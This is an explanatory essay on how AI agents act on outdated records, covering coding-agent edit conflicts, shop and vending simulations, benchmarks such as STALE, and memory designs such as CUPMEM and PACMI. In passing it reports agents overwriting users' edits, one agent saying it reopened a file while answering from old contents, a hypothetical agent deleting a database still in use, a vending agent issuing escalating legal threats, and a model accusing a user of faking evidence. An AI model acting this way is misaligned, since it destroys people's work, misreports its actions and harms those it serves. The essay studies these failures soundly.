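At 10:20 the shop's owner opens the file, lowers the threshold to 50 and saves it without telling the agent. Although the agent can't know the new threshold, it could know that other people work on the same files. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public collection of real coding sessions and found that the user changed the code in 59.0 percent of them.

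At 10:30 the owner asks the agent to add a surcharge for express delivery. With many editing tools, the model supplies the exact passage to replace and the new text, and the tool searches the file for that passage. If the model copies a passage containing the old threshold, the tool finds no match and the edit fails.

In the 2026 forum thread *Cursor got no working re-anchoring*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complains that edits to large files often fail at the end. Cursor replied that the tools read the current file from disk, but the model may have written its edit from an older version still in its context. Programs can change a file as well as people, and the same user reports failures after running one that automatically corrects code.

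A failed edit at least exposes the problem. If the agent writes the whole file back from its copy, with the surcharge added, the threshold returns to 100 without an error. A customer with an order of 60 then pays for shipping, although nobody decided to restore the old threshold. Programmers call this the *lost update* problem, in which two writers start from the same version and whoever saves last erases the other's work. The blog post *lost update problem humans ai agents* applies the term to people and coding agents, and describes replacing the whole file as the worst case.

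So far, the agent has not been told about the change. Cursor's agent, however, receives a list of the user's manual edits between turns and an instruction not to change anything the user has reverted, according to the company's reply in *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*. It still sometimes overwrites those edits. In *Editor can lose/overwrite code during iterative edits*, Cursor adds that this can happen even when the new request is unrelated to the code that gets overwritten. If the agent has the owner's change in its context and restores the old threshold anyway, it has failed to use evidence it had. The threads contain no complete logs, so it's unclear which error occurred in each case or how common either is.

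*Manual changes to files are not seen by agent*, a report by a user of Replit, another coding platform, describes a case that is harder to classify. The user told the agent that a file had changed and asked it to look again. The agent said it was opening the file, then answered from the old contents. The user suspected that the platform was keeping an outdated copy. If so, the agent had been told of the change but had no access to the new contents. It could not have given the right answer, but it could have reported that the change was missing from the version it saw.

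### A price noted yesterday

Suppose an agent runs a shop that buys each item from a supplier only after a customer orders it. The agent aims to charge 30 dollars more than the supplier does.

| Time | What happens | What the agent could know |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent looks up a coffee grinder and finds a price of 160 dollars. | The price, the time, and that the supplier guarantees the price only until evening. |
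| Monday, 10:01 | It stores the note "Grinder: 160 dollars". | The same facts, but the note omits the time and the guarantee. |
| Monday, 18:00 | The supplier raises the price to 200 dollars. | Nothing about the increase, only that suppliers change their prices. |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | A customer asks for a quote, and a search brings up the note. | That the price may have changed. It can tell the note's age only if the program stored the time. |
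| Tuesday, 10:02 | The agent sells the grinder for 190 dollars. | The current price, if it looks it up first. |

The shop now has to pay 200 dollars for a grinder it sold for 190. If the agent had checked the price, it would have asked for 230, so the error costs 40 dollars, assuming the customer would have paid the higher price. The increase was unannounced, but the agent had known on Monday morning that the price might not last. It lost that information a minute later, when it wrote the note.

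Now suppose the supplier emailed on Monday evening to announce a 25 percent increase for all kitchen appliances, and the agent stored the email. The email doesn't mention the grinder, so a similarity search for the grinder's price may rank the old note higher and leave the email out, in which case the model sets the price without it. If the search returns both texts and the model still uses the old price, the error lies in how the model handles them. In both cases the agent fails to use evidence it has stored, but fixing the search would help only in the first.

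Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a similar problem with a hotel booking. An agent learns that a hotel is sold out on 10 January, but ordinary retrieval may still return the earlier note because it is as relevant to the question as before. The agent may then recommend the hotel.

Wang and colleagues also point out that an outdated record affects other records that depend on it. The shop's agent might have concluded from the 160-dollar price that the grinder was cheaper than its rivals, and decided to feature it on the front page. Correcting the price in the first note would leave that conclusion and plan in place, and they might not mention the price.

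### A task marked "done"

On Thursday afternoon, an agent moves a shop's customer records to a new database. The tests pass, but a colleague wants to watch the new database overnight before relying on it. The agent's history has become too long, so the program running it replaces the history with a summary that includes the line "customer records moved: done". That night the colleague finds a fault, switches the shop back to the old database and leaves a comment on the task's page. On Friday the agent resumes from the summary and deletes the old database, which the shop is using again.

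On Thursday, the agent knew that the move was provisional, but the summary left this out. The agent could not have known about the fault overnight. On Friday morning, the comment was on a page the agent had not opened, so the change was still unannounced. But the agent knew it might not be able to restore what it was about to delete, which was a good reason to check the page first. If the program had put the comment into the agent's context, the same deletion would have been a case of unused evidence.

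A record that something is still pending can also go stale. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models of the time run a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders goods by email, and the supplier delivers them to a storage room a few days later. The simulation then emails the agent that the goods have arrived, and the agent has to tell a second agent, which stands in for a worker on site, to stock the machine.

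In one run, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before an order had arrived. The goods came later, but the agent kept acting as if the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one message it demanded 30,926.50 dollars, including a refund of 272.50 dollars for the goods. The agent's record that the storage room was empty was correct at the time of the check. If the delivery notification reached the agent as designed, it had the evidence to correct that record but did not use it for weeks.

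In another run, which ended better, an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that the business had failed and stopped doing useful work. More than 800 messages later, it was telling a story about itself in which it reread an email and noticed the date, which was after its failed attempt to stock the machine. The agent tried again and made some sales. A model's story about itself is weak evidence of how it reached a decision, but this one at least includes the comparison that mattered, between the date of the email and the date of the failed attempt.

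In the most typical failure in these trials, an agent ordered goods, received a confirmation with an expected delivery date, and treated the goods as delivered once that date came, although they might not arrive until later in the day. When the second agent reported that it could not find them, the first often tried to solve a problem that did not exist, when it only needed to wait or check again later. This looks like acting on a stale record, but the record that the goods were on their way was still correct. The agent had assumed a change that had not happened yet. Distrusting old records would therefore not prevent this error, and might make it more common.

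A word such as "done" can also refer to different stages of a task. In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation, one agent manages 20 vending machines. Goods in a shared warehouse are tracked separately from goods on the machines' shelves, because customers can buy only what is on the shelves. A summary that calls an item "restocked" might mean that the agent has ordered it, received it or had someone put it on the shelf. If the summary doesn't specify which, a later reader can't tell what would make it out of date.

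Software other than language models can also have stale status records. Anthropic had to fix panels that showed Claude Code users background tasks marked "Running" when they no longer were. Such software can correct itself once it receives the full current status, but an agent may receive that status and still act on the old one.

### Why stale records look current

Text in an agent's context does not show when it has gone out of date. A price that a tool returned yesterday looks the same as one it returned a minute ago, unless the program has added the time. The order of the text shows which price came first but not how much time passed between them. Anthropic has added last-modified dates to Claude Code's memory files to help the model judge which are still fresh. The model can work out a record's age from the date, but it still needs some idea of how quickly that kind of information changes.

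A model does not experience the wait between two messages. It runs only when the program calls it, so a reply that comes after ten hours is just the next piece of text, like one that comes after ten seconds. The program can include the time in the text, but the model still has to connect it with the records it affects.

Some models failed to make that connection even when given the current year. The incidents show that a model can receive evidence and not use it. What a model learned in training does not count as a stale record here, because it is in neither the context nor stored memory.

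In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that Google's model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user asked about this, the model gave an apology that still placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future. Another user's report, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, quotes comments on a document with sources from January and March 2025. The comments give the current date as 3 April 2025 but recommend discussing events from those months as future possibilities.

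Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 made the same mistake in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release. He showed it news articles and images from 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model's responses called them fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. It accepted the date once it had access to current information.

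Some of this suspicion was reasonable, since a user can fake an article but doesn't control the source of search results. Still, people always use a model after its training data end, so the last year in those data is a poor guess at the present. These anecdotes are about models from 2025 and don't show how often such errors occurred or whether newer models make them.

A new message can also conflict with an old record without openly contradicting it. Chao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of such conflict. In the first, the message and the record concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the second, the message concerns something else but has implications that undermine the record. In their example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors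 by dry heat, which suggests the user has moved.

The scorpion makes it less likely that the user is in Portland, but the user might be on holiday, so the agent has more reason to ask where the user is than to change the address. The more inference a message requires, the less obvious it is that an agent overlooking it has failed to use evidence. It can therefore be hard to tell an unannounced change from unused evidence, though the difference is clear enough when the agent has received the new price or the owner's edit.

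Summaries and notes can also omit the conditions on which a record depends, as in the price and database cases. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting by a language model may introduce errors. An agent that later finds such an error in its notes may be unable to tell it from a stale record.

In the vending trials, the date when an agent stopped selling had little to do with when its memory filled up, even though an agent can't use evidence that has dropped out of its context window. The correlation across the averages for nine models was only 0.17. Nine models are too few to rule out a connection, but agents based on Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days on average, and their memory did not fill up until day 32.

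### When a check is worth its cost

Whether the shop's agent should look up the grinder's price again depends partly on how likely the price is to have changed. Suppose the supplier changes it at a constant average rate of once in 72 hours. A change is then equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was, and the probability of at least one change in *t* hours is

P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/72).

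A record 24 hours old is therefore wrong with probability 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 0.28, if we ignore the chance that the price changed and then changed back. This is slightly less than 24/72, or 0.33, because several changes may fall on the same day, leaving other days with none. For the same reason, the probability after 72 hours is 0.63, not 1.

Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong record and *C* the cost of a check. Checking pays when

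P(*t*) × *L* > *C*.

With a loss of 40 dollars, the expected loss from using the day-old price is 11.34 dollars (40 times the unrounded probability, which is about 0.28). The agent should check the current price if checking costs less than that. Looking up a price online almost certainly does, but sending someone to inspect a vending machine may not.

The same formula gives the age at which a check starts to pay:

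*t* = −72 × ln(1 − *C*/*L*).

A check that costs 1 dollar is worth making once the record is about 1.8 hours old. A check that costs 5 dollars is worth making after about 9.6 hours. This assumes that the check returns the right price and that the agent uses it.

The Cursor user who complained about failed edits made a similar comparison for files, arguing that rereading a file before every edit would cost less than paying for the failed edit, the model's attempt to diagnose it, and the second try. That is one user's estimate, but it illustrates that the loss from an error can include the cost of recovering from it.

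A constant rate is a bad assumption when changes follow a schedule. A supplier who sets new prices every third midnight also averages one change in 72 hours, but an agent that knows the schedule can tell whether the supplier has repriced since the agent made its note. Without the schedule, the agent should give a day-old price a one in three chance of being wrong.

A constant rate of change is also a bad assumption for files, which people tend to change in bursts. Suppose a developer edits a file only on every ninth day, at 14:00, 15:30 and 17:00, which again averages one change per 72 hours. At a random moment, a 24-hour-old copy has only a 27/216, or 12.5 percent, chance of being out of date. But between 14:00 and 17:00 on an editing day, a copy just one hour old is out of date two-thirds of the time, while the constant rate would give 1.4 percent. An agent is especially likely to receive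 a request during those hours because the developer is working on the file then.

An order is very unlikely to arrive an hour after the agent places it and much more likely to arrive on the day the supplier named. So the vending agents would have done better to check their storage at the end of that day than to check more often as the order got older.

The formula also applies only while the agent has received no evidence of a change. Once the supplier has announced the increase, the old price is wrong regardless of its age, and the expected loss from using it is the full 40 dollars. An agent that still estimated the loss from the age of its note would underestimate it by almost 29 dollars.

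## What tests of language models show

Unlike the users who complain about their agents, researchers who run a test control what evidence the model receives.

### Changes that users imply but never announce

The STALE benchmark, which Chao and colleagues published in May 2026, has 400 scenarios. In each, a user says something about their life and later says something that makes it out of date, without pointing this out. In half the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute, as with the move from Seattle to Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the cyclist who broke his leg.

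Language models wrote the statements, and the researchers reviewed every scenario by hand. They turned each statement into a short conversation and placed the two conversations among 48 unrelated ones, which made a history of about 150,000 tokens. They screened the unrelated conversations so that only the later statement revealed the change.

Each scenario comes with three questions, making 1,200 in total. For the cyclist, they are roughly these:

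- *Recognition:* Does the user still cycle to work? The model passes if it realizes that he may not.
- *False premise:* Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike? The model passes if it objects or mentions the change.
- *Unprompted action:* Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? The model passes only if the plan suits someone with a broken leg.

The researchers asked each question separately, so a model could not use one question as a hint for another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

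| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem (with GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute: recognition | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 |
| Same attribute: false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Same attribute: action | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 |
| Spreading change: recognition | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Spreading change: false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
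| Spreading change: action | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models and memory systems, but it answered only 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. When both statements concerned the same attribute, it identified 92 percent of the outdated beliefs but rejected only 30 percent of the false premises. So in at least 62 percent of these scenarios, it identified a belief as outdated but still accepted a question that assumed the belief was true.

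Some of this gap may come from the wording of the questions. The word "still" hints that something may have changed, whereas the premise question is a request for help that assumes nothing has. A model might suspect that the user no longer cycles but write the maintenance plan anyway because the user asked for it. The premise test therefore measures a model's willingness to object as well as what it takes to be true.

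The action question contains neither the hint nor the false premise, and Gemini scored 71 percent on it, between its other two scores. Replies that are too vague also count as failures, so not every failure here comes from an outdated belief.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) points out that an open-ended reply may depend on a stale assumption without stating it, which can make the assumption hard to spot. For example, a commute plan might recommend quiet streets and a place to shower without saying that the user cycles. If the user no longer cycles, checking the plan's factual claims would not reveal the problem.

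### Evidence retrieved and then ignored

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. It stores notes on past conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant to a question. They ran it with GPT-4o-mini and checked whether the 20 notes it retrieved included the evidence of the change.

LightMem retrieved this evidence for 310 of the 400 recognition questions and 310 of the 400 premise questions (77.5 percent each). When it had retrieved the evidence, it still got 56.1 percent of the recognition questions wrong and 99.0 percent of the premise questions, all but three. It retrieved the evidence for 67.8 percent of the action questions and failed 78.6 percent of those.

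When the model had the note about the broken leg in its context as it answered, its failures were failures to use evidence. So were the failures of models without a memory system, because the history they received always included both statements. Forgetting might explain the remaining failures, if the new statement was missing from the store or the search could not find it.

Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new evidence. It compared each new note with the three existing notes that seemed closest, and in 60.5 percent of cases these included the old statement. But it classified only 3.3 percent of those old notes as needing an update, so most stayed in the store beside the new ones.

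The old evidence then ranked first in 84.5 percent of searches for the premise questions, and the new evidence in only 7.5 percent. Ranking can't be the whole explanation, because most answers to the action questions were also wrong, even though the old evidence ranked first in only 25.5 percent of those searches.

The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence about memory systems than it appears, because GPT-4o-mini rejected none of the false premises even when it received the conversations directly. It might have failed with any memory system that simply gave it the relevant notes, and a stronger model might have used the same notes better.

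Chao and colleagues also examined attention in two Qwen3.5 models. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. The weights from the question tended to lean more towards the newer conversation when the models answered correctly than when they answered wrongly, especially in the middle layers. This is only a correlation, based on at most 20 scenarios per group. Attending more to the new evidence might have helped the models, or some scenarios might have contained clearer hints that both attracted attention and made the question easier.

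STALE is also limited as a test of agents. It uses invented conversations about people's lives rather than files or prices, and each scenario contains a single change. The same is true of the number of changes in the 100 cases that Wang and colleagues wrote to test their remedy. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8 percent of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped write the questions, which might have favoured Gemini models.

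Developers have since released newer models. *TRACE* (2026) reports results for a Gemini model on the 200 scenarios in which a change spreads to another attribute. With a baseline called Static, the model answered 78 percent correctly in the first group of scenarios and 70 percent in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46 percent on such scenarios in the original test.

This doesn't show that the model itself was better. With two other ways of handling memory, the same model scored 10 percent or less in both groups, and with the method *TRACE* proposes it scored at least 90 percent. The way a system handles memory can therefore change its score by far more than the difference between 46 and 78 percent.

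### When a value changes many times

In STALE, the model has to infer what changed. Another kind of test gives the model every new value explicitly, so the only difficulty is ignoring the old ones. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier information disrupts the recall of later information.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models long lists of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". Each of the 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values in turn, mixed in with those of the other categories. The models then had to report each category's current value, which was always the last one listed for it.

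Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of values *n*:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log *n*.

In this pattern, each doubling of *n* lowers the score by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 10 values to 20 lowers it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one fell to zero by 400 values. The largest models declined more slowly.

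Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category. When there were few values, models tended to give one from just before the last. With more values, the errors came from much further back, and at the highest numbers of values, models increasingly gave values that had never been on the list.

Longer lists also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the list the same length and varied only the number of categories to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories, but less than 5 percent of the time with 46. Text length alone can't explain this drop. But reporting 46 values also requires a longer answer and more searching, so this control doesn't fully isolate the effect of old values.

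Telling models to forget the earlier values of a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values. It also shifted the errors to cluster just before the instruction. Models could say that the right answer was at the end of the list, but this did not help them retrieve it.

Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange into the list. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant gave made-up answers, so that everything before the exchange looked like a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values as it did with 30 to 45 without the exchange.

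Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models with up to 300 values per category, and also asked for the first value in each category from the same lists. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94 percent with 3 values to 3 percent with 300. Accuracy for the first value was still 96 percent with 50 values but 25 percent with 300. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, in which new information disrupts memory of old information more than the reverse.

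Of 9,753 wrong answers about the latest value, 56.1 percent were earlier values of the same category and 42.5 percent contained no value. Only 0.2 percent were invented, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's finding that the share of invented values grew.

The models differed greatly in accuracy. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy across all list lengths into a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170.3, an average accuracy of about 91 percent on the study's logarithmic scale, and GPT-5 scored 99.2, or about 53 percent.

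Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o4-mini, both scored exactly 22.0. If we join the tested lengths with straight lines, this is the score of a model that gets everything right with 3 values and everything wrong from 10 values on:

100 × (log₁₀ 11 − log₁₀ 4) / 2 ≈ 22.0.

This sudden collapse is surprising, especially since o1 recalled every first value, even from the longest lists. It might come from a fault in the test rather than confusion between values.

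An agent that records a price every hour would soon have many old values in its context, although a program could easily pick out the latest. In STALE, only one old statement competes with one new one. Models did well on these lists when each category had 3 values, so competition between values probably explains only a small part of their failures on STALE. Having to infer the change and deal with false premises probably matters more.

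### When only time has passed

Sometimes an agent's only reason to doubt a record is its age. To test whether agents take age into account, Cheng and colleagues created 1,864 conversations covering 76 kinds of situation. In one kind, an agent books a flight, and the user later asks whether the booking still stands.

Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The gap lengths depended on how quickly the kind of information in the conversation changes. At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from the conversation. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which the judges had a clear preference.

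Each model's score was the average of two percentages: how often it used a tool when people thought it should, and how often it answered directly when people thought it should. A model that always uses a tool gets 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the models had no way to know how much time had passed. Most of the 18 scored close to 50 percent, and the best scored slightly above 55 percent. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. Most models used tools more often in both kinds of case, so timestamps made them more cautious but not much better at telling when to check.

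The models also used tools more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. An agent that did this would misjudge the information's age when a user returned after a day to ask a single question.

Written reasoning helped little. Six Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had timestamps available but mentioned them in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

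A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but not most other models. Extra training on some of the situations greatly improved several small models' performance on the others, which suggests that models can learn this skill.

The test measures how well models agree with people's preferences, not whether the information had changed. People may want an agent to check when it isn't worth the effort, or to trust a record they should doubt. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

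### When the world changes during a task

In newer tests, something changes while the agent is working. Liu and colleagues gave agents 40 questions that required combining facts from several files. They put a false statement into at least one file, waited for the agent to read it, and then restored the original text without telling the agent. They counted an answer as correct only if it agreed with the restored text.

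When nothing changed, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. With the silent change, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24. Some of these correct answers may have come from training rather than from checking the file again, since the questions are from a public collection based on Wikipedia.

In another version, the program notified the agent that the file had been modified but did not provide the new contents. The scores rose only to 26, 23 and 31 out of 40, even though the agents had evidence that their copy was out of date and could have read the file again.

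*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents fail to look for new information or fail to use it once they see it. An agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted the information in a user's email and calendar. After the booking site showed the agent a session's location, the location changed. The agent could still open the page listing the session, which now showed the new location.

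When the site gave no further information before the agent confirmed the booking, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks. When the site showed a reminder to check, with a link to the page, it succeeded in only 2 of 16. When the site displayed the new location beside the reminder, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Opus 5 could therefore use the new location but almost never looked for it. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a similar finding from other research, in which agents succeeded on 76.25 percent of tasks when useful information was in their instructions and 55.88 percent when they had to find it in the environment.

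Receiving evidence may be enough when it is explicit and arrives at the right moment. This could explain why the clinic result differs from STALE, where models often had the evidence but did not use it. The clinic site displayed the new location plainly just before the decision. In STALE, the evidence was a hint somewhere in a very long history, and the model had to work out what it meant.

In a second task, Kadu and colleagues had agents approve insurance claims after the limit in the policy had changed. The correct amount was

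approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

Suppose a customer claims 900 dollars with a deductible of 100, and the limit falls from 1,000 to 500. The agent should approve 500 dollars, but one that relies on the old limit would approve 800.

Opus 5 checked the policy again without a reminder and succeeded in all 10 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 tasks, and in 9 of 10 when the current policy appeared again before approval. Sonnet 5's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper.

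Opus 5 failed to check in one task and always checked in another, so neither result shows how careful it is in general. The tasks differed in many ways, and the study doesn't show which difference mattered. It also used few tasks, all in one simulated workplace. But the researchers did confirm from logs that the agents had seen the old value before it changed, which rules out one way an agent could be blamed unfairly in such a test.

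Agents that keep notes from earlier tasks can also have outdated information about how their tools work. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a test with unannounced changes to the environment before some tasks. Agents can discover these changes by using their tools.

*Experience Rot* tests whether agents check before reusing what they learned from an older version of the software. Some changes, such as a new field, appear in a tool's description. Others change what a number means without changing the description, so an agent could not detect them by reading the description alone. For example, priority 1 might change from the lowest of four levels to the highest. The study's subtitle states that experienced agents fail where novices succeed, perhaps because novices have no old habits to follow.

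*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts how often agents try a command that worked before the tools changed but no longer does. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. The count includes both an agent's first outdated call, which may be reasonable because the agent has no sign of the change yet, and repeated calls that ignore the evidence of an earlier failure.

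When the test combined several difficulties, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls because they gave up early, so a low count of outdated calls is not always a good result.

Giving the agents a memory reduced outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number rose from 2.38 to 2.76, possibly because its memory preserved the old commands.

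## Three remedies: revise the memory, judge it at use, or look again

Developers have tried three remedies for stale records, which more memory alone does not fix. The remedies are based on different views of where the fault lies. The first revises old records as soon as new information arrives, on the view that the fault lies in what the memory contains. The second keeps the whole history and helps the model judge, when it needs a record, whether that record still applies. The third treats every stored copy as unreliable and uses it mainly to show the agent where to look again.

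### Revising when new information arrives

Chao and colleagues built a memory system called CUPMEM after finding that LightMem left most old notes unchanged beside the new ones. CUPMEM is designed to resolve conflicts between old and new information when the new information arrives, before anyone asks a question that depends on it.

CUPMEM stores information about a user in 33 slots, grouped into ten areas such as health, location and transport. When the man who cycles to work later says he has broken his leg, a language model picks out the passages in that conversation that are relevant to his present situation and turns them into proposed changes. Here the change is a new physical limitation, which belongs under health.

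The system then searches for old entries that the change might affect. It checks the slots that the news directly concerns, other areas that common sense suggests, and, as a fallback, a limited number of entries elsewhere. A broken leg is likely to affect transport, so the search can find the entry about cycling even though the man never mentioned cycling and his leg together.

For each entry it finds, a language model chooses one of four verdicts: *keep*, *stale*, *replace* or *unknown*. *Unknown* suits the cyclist, because the system should no longer assume that he will cycle to work, but he hasn't said how he will get there now. CUPMEM archives stale entries instead of deleting them.

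CUPMEM identifies the assumptions behind each question and compares them with the verdicts. The answering model can rely only on entries that are still active, and it receives stale ones only as history. For example, a request for a bicycle maintenance plan depends on the man still cycling, and the system blocks that assumption.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on the STALE benchmark from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The model went from rejecting none of the false premises to rejecting 78 percent when both statements concerned the same attribute and 75 percent when a change in one attribute had to carry over to another.

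The improvement was much smaller when the question gave no hint of the old state. The model used the new information in 32 percent of the same-attribute scenarios and 43 percent of the others when asked for something like a commute plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 71 and 55 percent on these questions without a memory system. CUPMEM has little to check when a question assumes nothing false, and the model must still turn the right entries into a sensible plan.

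The grading may have been a little harsh. When people checked 80 such replies from two other models, the automatic grader had marked as failures one in six of the replies they considered acceptable. If it did the same to CUPMEM's replies, CUPMEM's true scores would be about 38 and 52 percent, still far below the scores for false premises.

The same researchers built CUPMEM and the benchmark. They chose the slots without using the benchmark's list of topics and fixed them before the test, which reduces the risk that they tailored CUPMEM to the benchmark. But they knew that each scenario would contain one implied change in a person's everyday life. The slots suit such changes well but have no obvious place for a supplier's prices or the contents of a file. CUPMEM cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem.

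#### Following the consequences of a change

PACMI, the system Wang and colleagues propose, records how memories depend on one another. In their hotel example, a memory that the hotel has rooms supports a claim, which the agent used in a decision. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the original memory as *superseded*. It then follows the links and marks the claim as *needs verification* and the decision as *historical only*. Everything else stays *active*, including a memory that reads much like the outdated one but does not depend on it.

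These states change the order in which PACMI retrieves memories. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the similarity score of an active memory and 0.04 to that of one that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from a historical one and 0.22 from a superseded one. The new evidence gets a further 0.06. Suppose the old memory about the hotel has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and the news that it is sold out has a similarity of only 0.50:

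- old memory: 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58
- news: 0.50 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.68

The news now ranks higher, if we ignore two smaller bonuses for recency and for matching topics. For questions about the past, PACMI raises the scores of superseded memories because an old record may be the right answer.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with three questions: one about the present, one about the past and one that assumed something outdated. PACMI answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly. The best alternative, which links related notes but does not track whether they are still valid, answered 271 correctly. The entire gap came from the questions with outdated assumptions.

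The results are weaker evidence for PACMI's main idea, which is to follow links to dependent memories. Without this step, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and PACMI could retrieve five entries, so the answering model nearly always received the new evidence anyway. The links might be more useful in a larger memory.

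The researchers also supplied the links, whereas a working agent would have to infer them from its notes. In their cases, every memory that depended on an outdated one was also outdated, so the test could not show whether PACMI discards conclusions that are still true.

#### When revision means rewriting

A simpler way to update a memory is to have a model rewrite it, but this can destroy information. One such system in Wang and colleagues' comparison correctly answered all 100 questions about the present, but only 42 of the 100 about the past. In one case, it had changed a user's recorded profession from accountant to data scientist and then could not identify the previous one.

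Repeated rewriting can also damage memories the agent still needs. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their experience into written lessons and keep revising them. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from 19 visual puzzles and their correct solutions, updating the lessons after each puzzle. It could solve all 19 puzzles without a memory, but after ten rounds of this it solved only about 53 percent of them. When it instead drew lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

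The researchers then varied what the model could do to its notes in a larger set of puzzles. Accuracy was 43.2 percent when it rewrote notes in place and 64.0 percent when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, so deleting notes was less harmful than editing them. Accuracy was 76.6 percent when it kept the raw records of past puzzles, with no lessons.

More capable models had the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without a memory. With full control over its own memory, it peaked at 80 percent, then fell to 68 percent after 400 steps.

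These were lessons about solving problems, not records of prices or users' lives. A lesson can fail because the model generalizes too far, which is less of a risk with a price. But one fault Zhang and colleagues identify, leaving out the conditions under which a lesson applies, can affect any kind of note. The shop's agent did this when it recorded the coffee grinder's price but not how long the supplier guaranteed that price.

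The study is stronger evidence against overwriting old records than against marking them as outdated, and CUPMEM and PACMI mostly mark them. However, a model also decides which records to mark, and a wrong decision could hide a record that is still true. The tests of both systems involved only one change per case, so they can't show whether the marks would stay accurate after hundreds of updates.

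### Keeping the history and judging at use

A system can avoid deciding too early by keeping everything. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of APEX-MEM, which only adds to its store and resolves changes when it receives a question. A bad judgement then affects one answer and leaves the evidence intact. But the system must retrieve the relevant history and judge it again for every question.

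Dates are the most obvious aid to such judgements, but a date can describe different things. *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes the timestamp of a memory from the period during which a fact is valid. If an agent has a note from Monday that a shop opens at nine, the date shows when the agent learned this, not when the opening hours took effect or when they will end.

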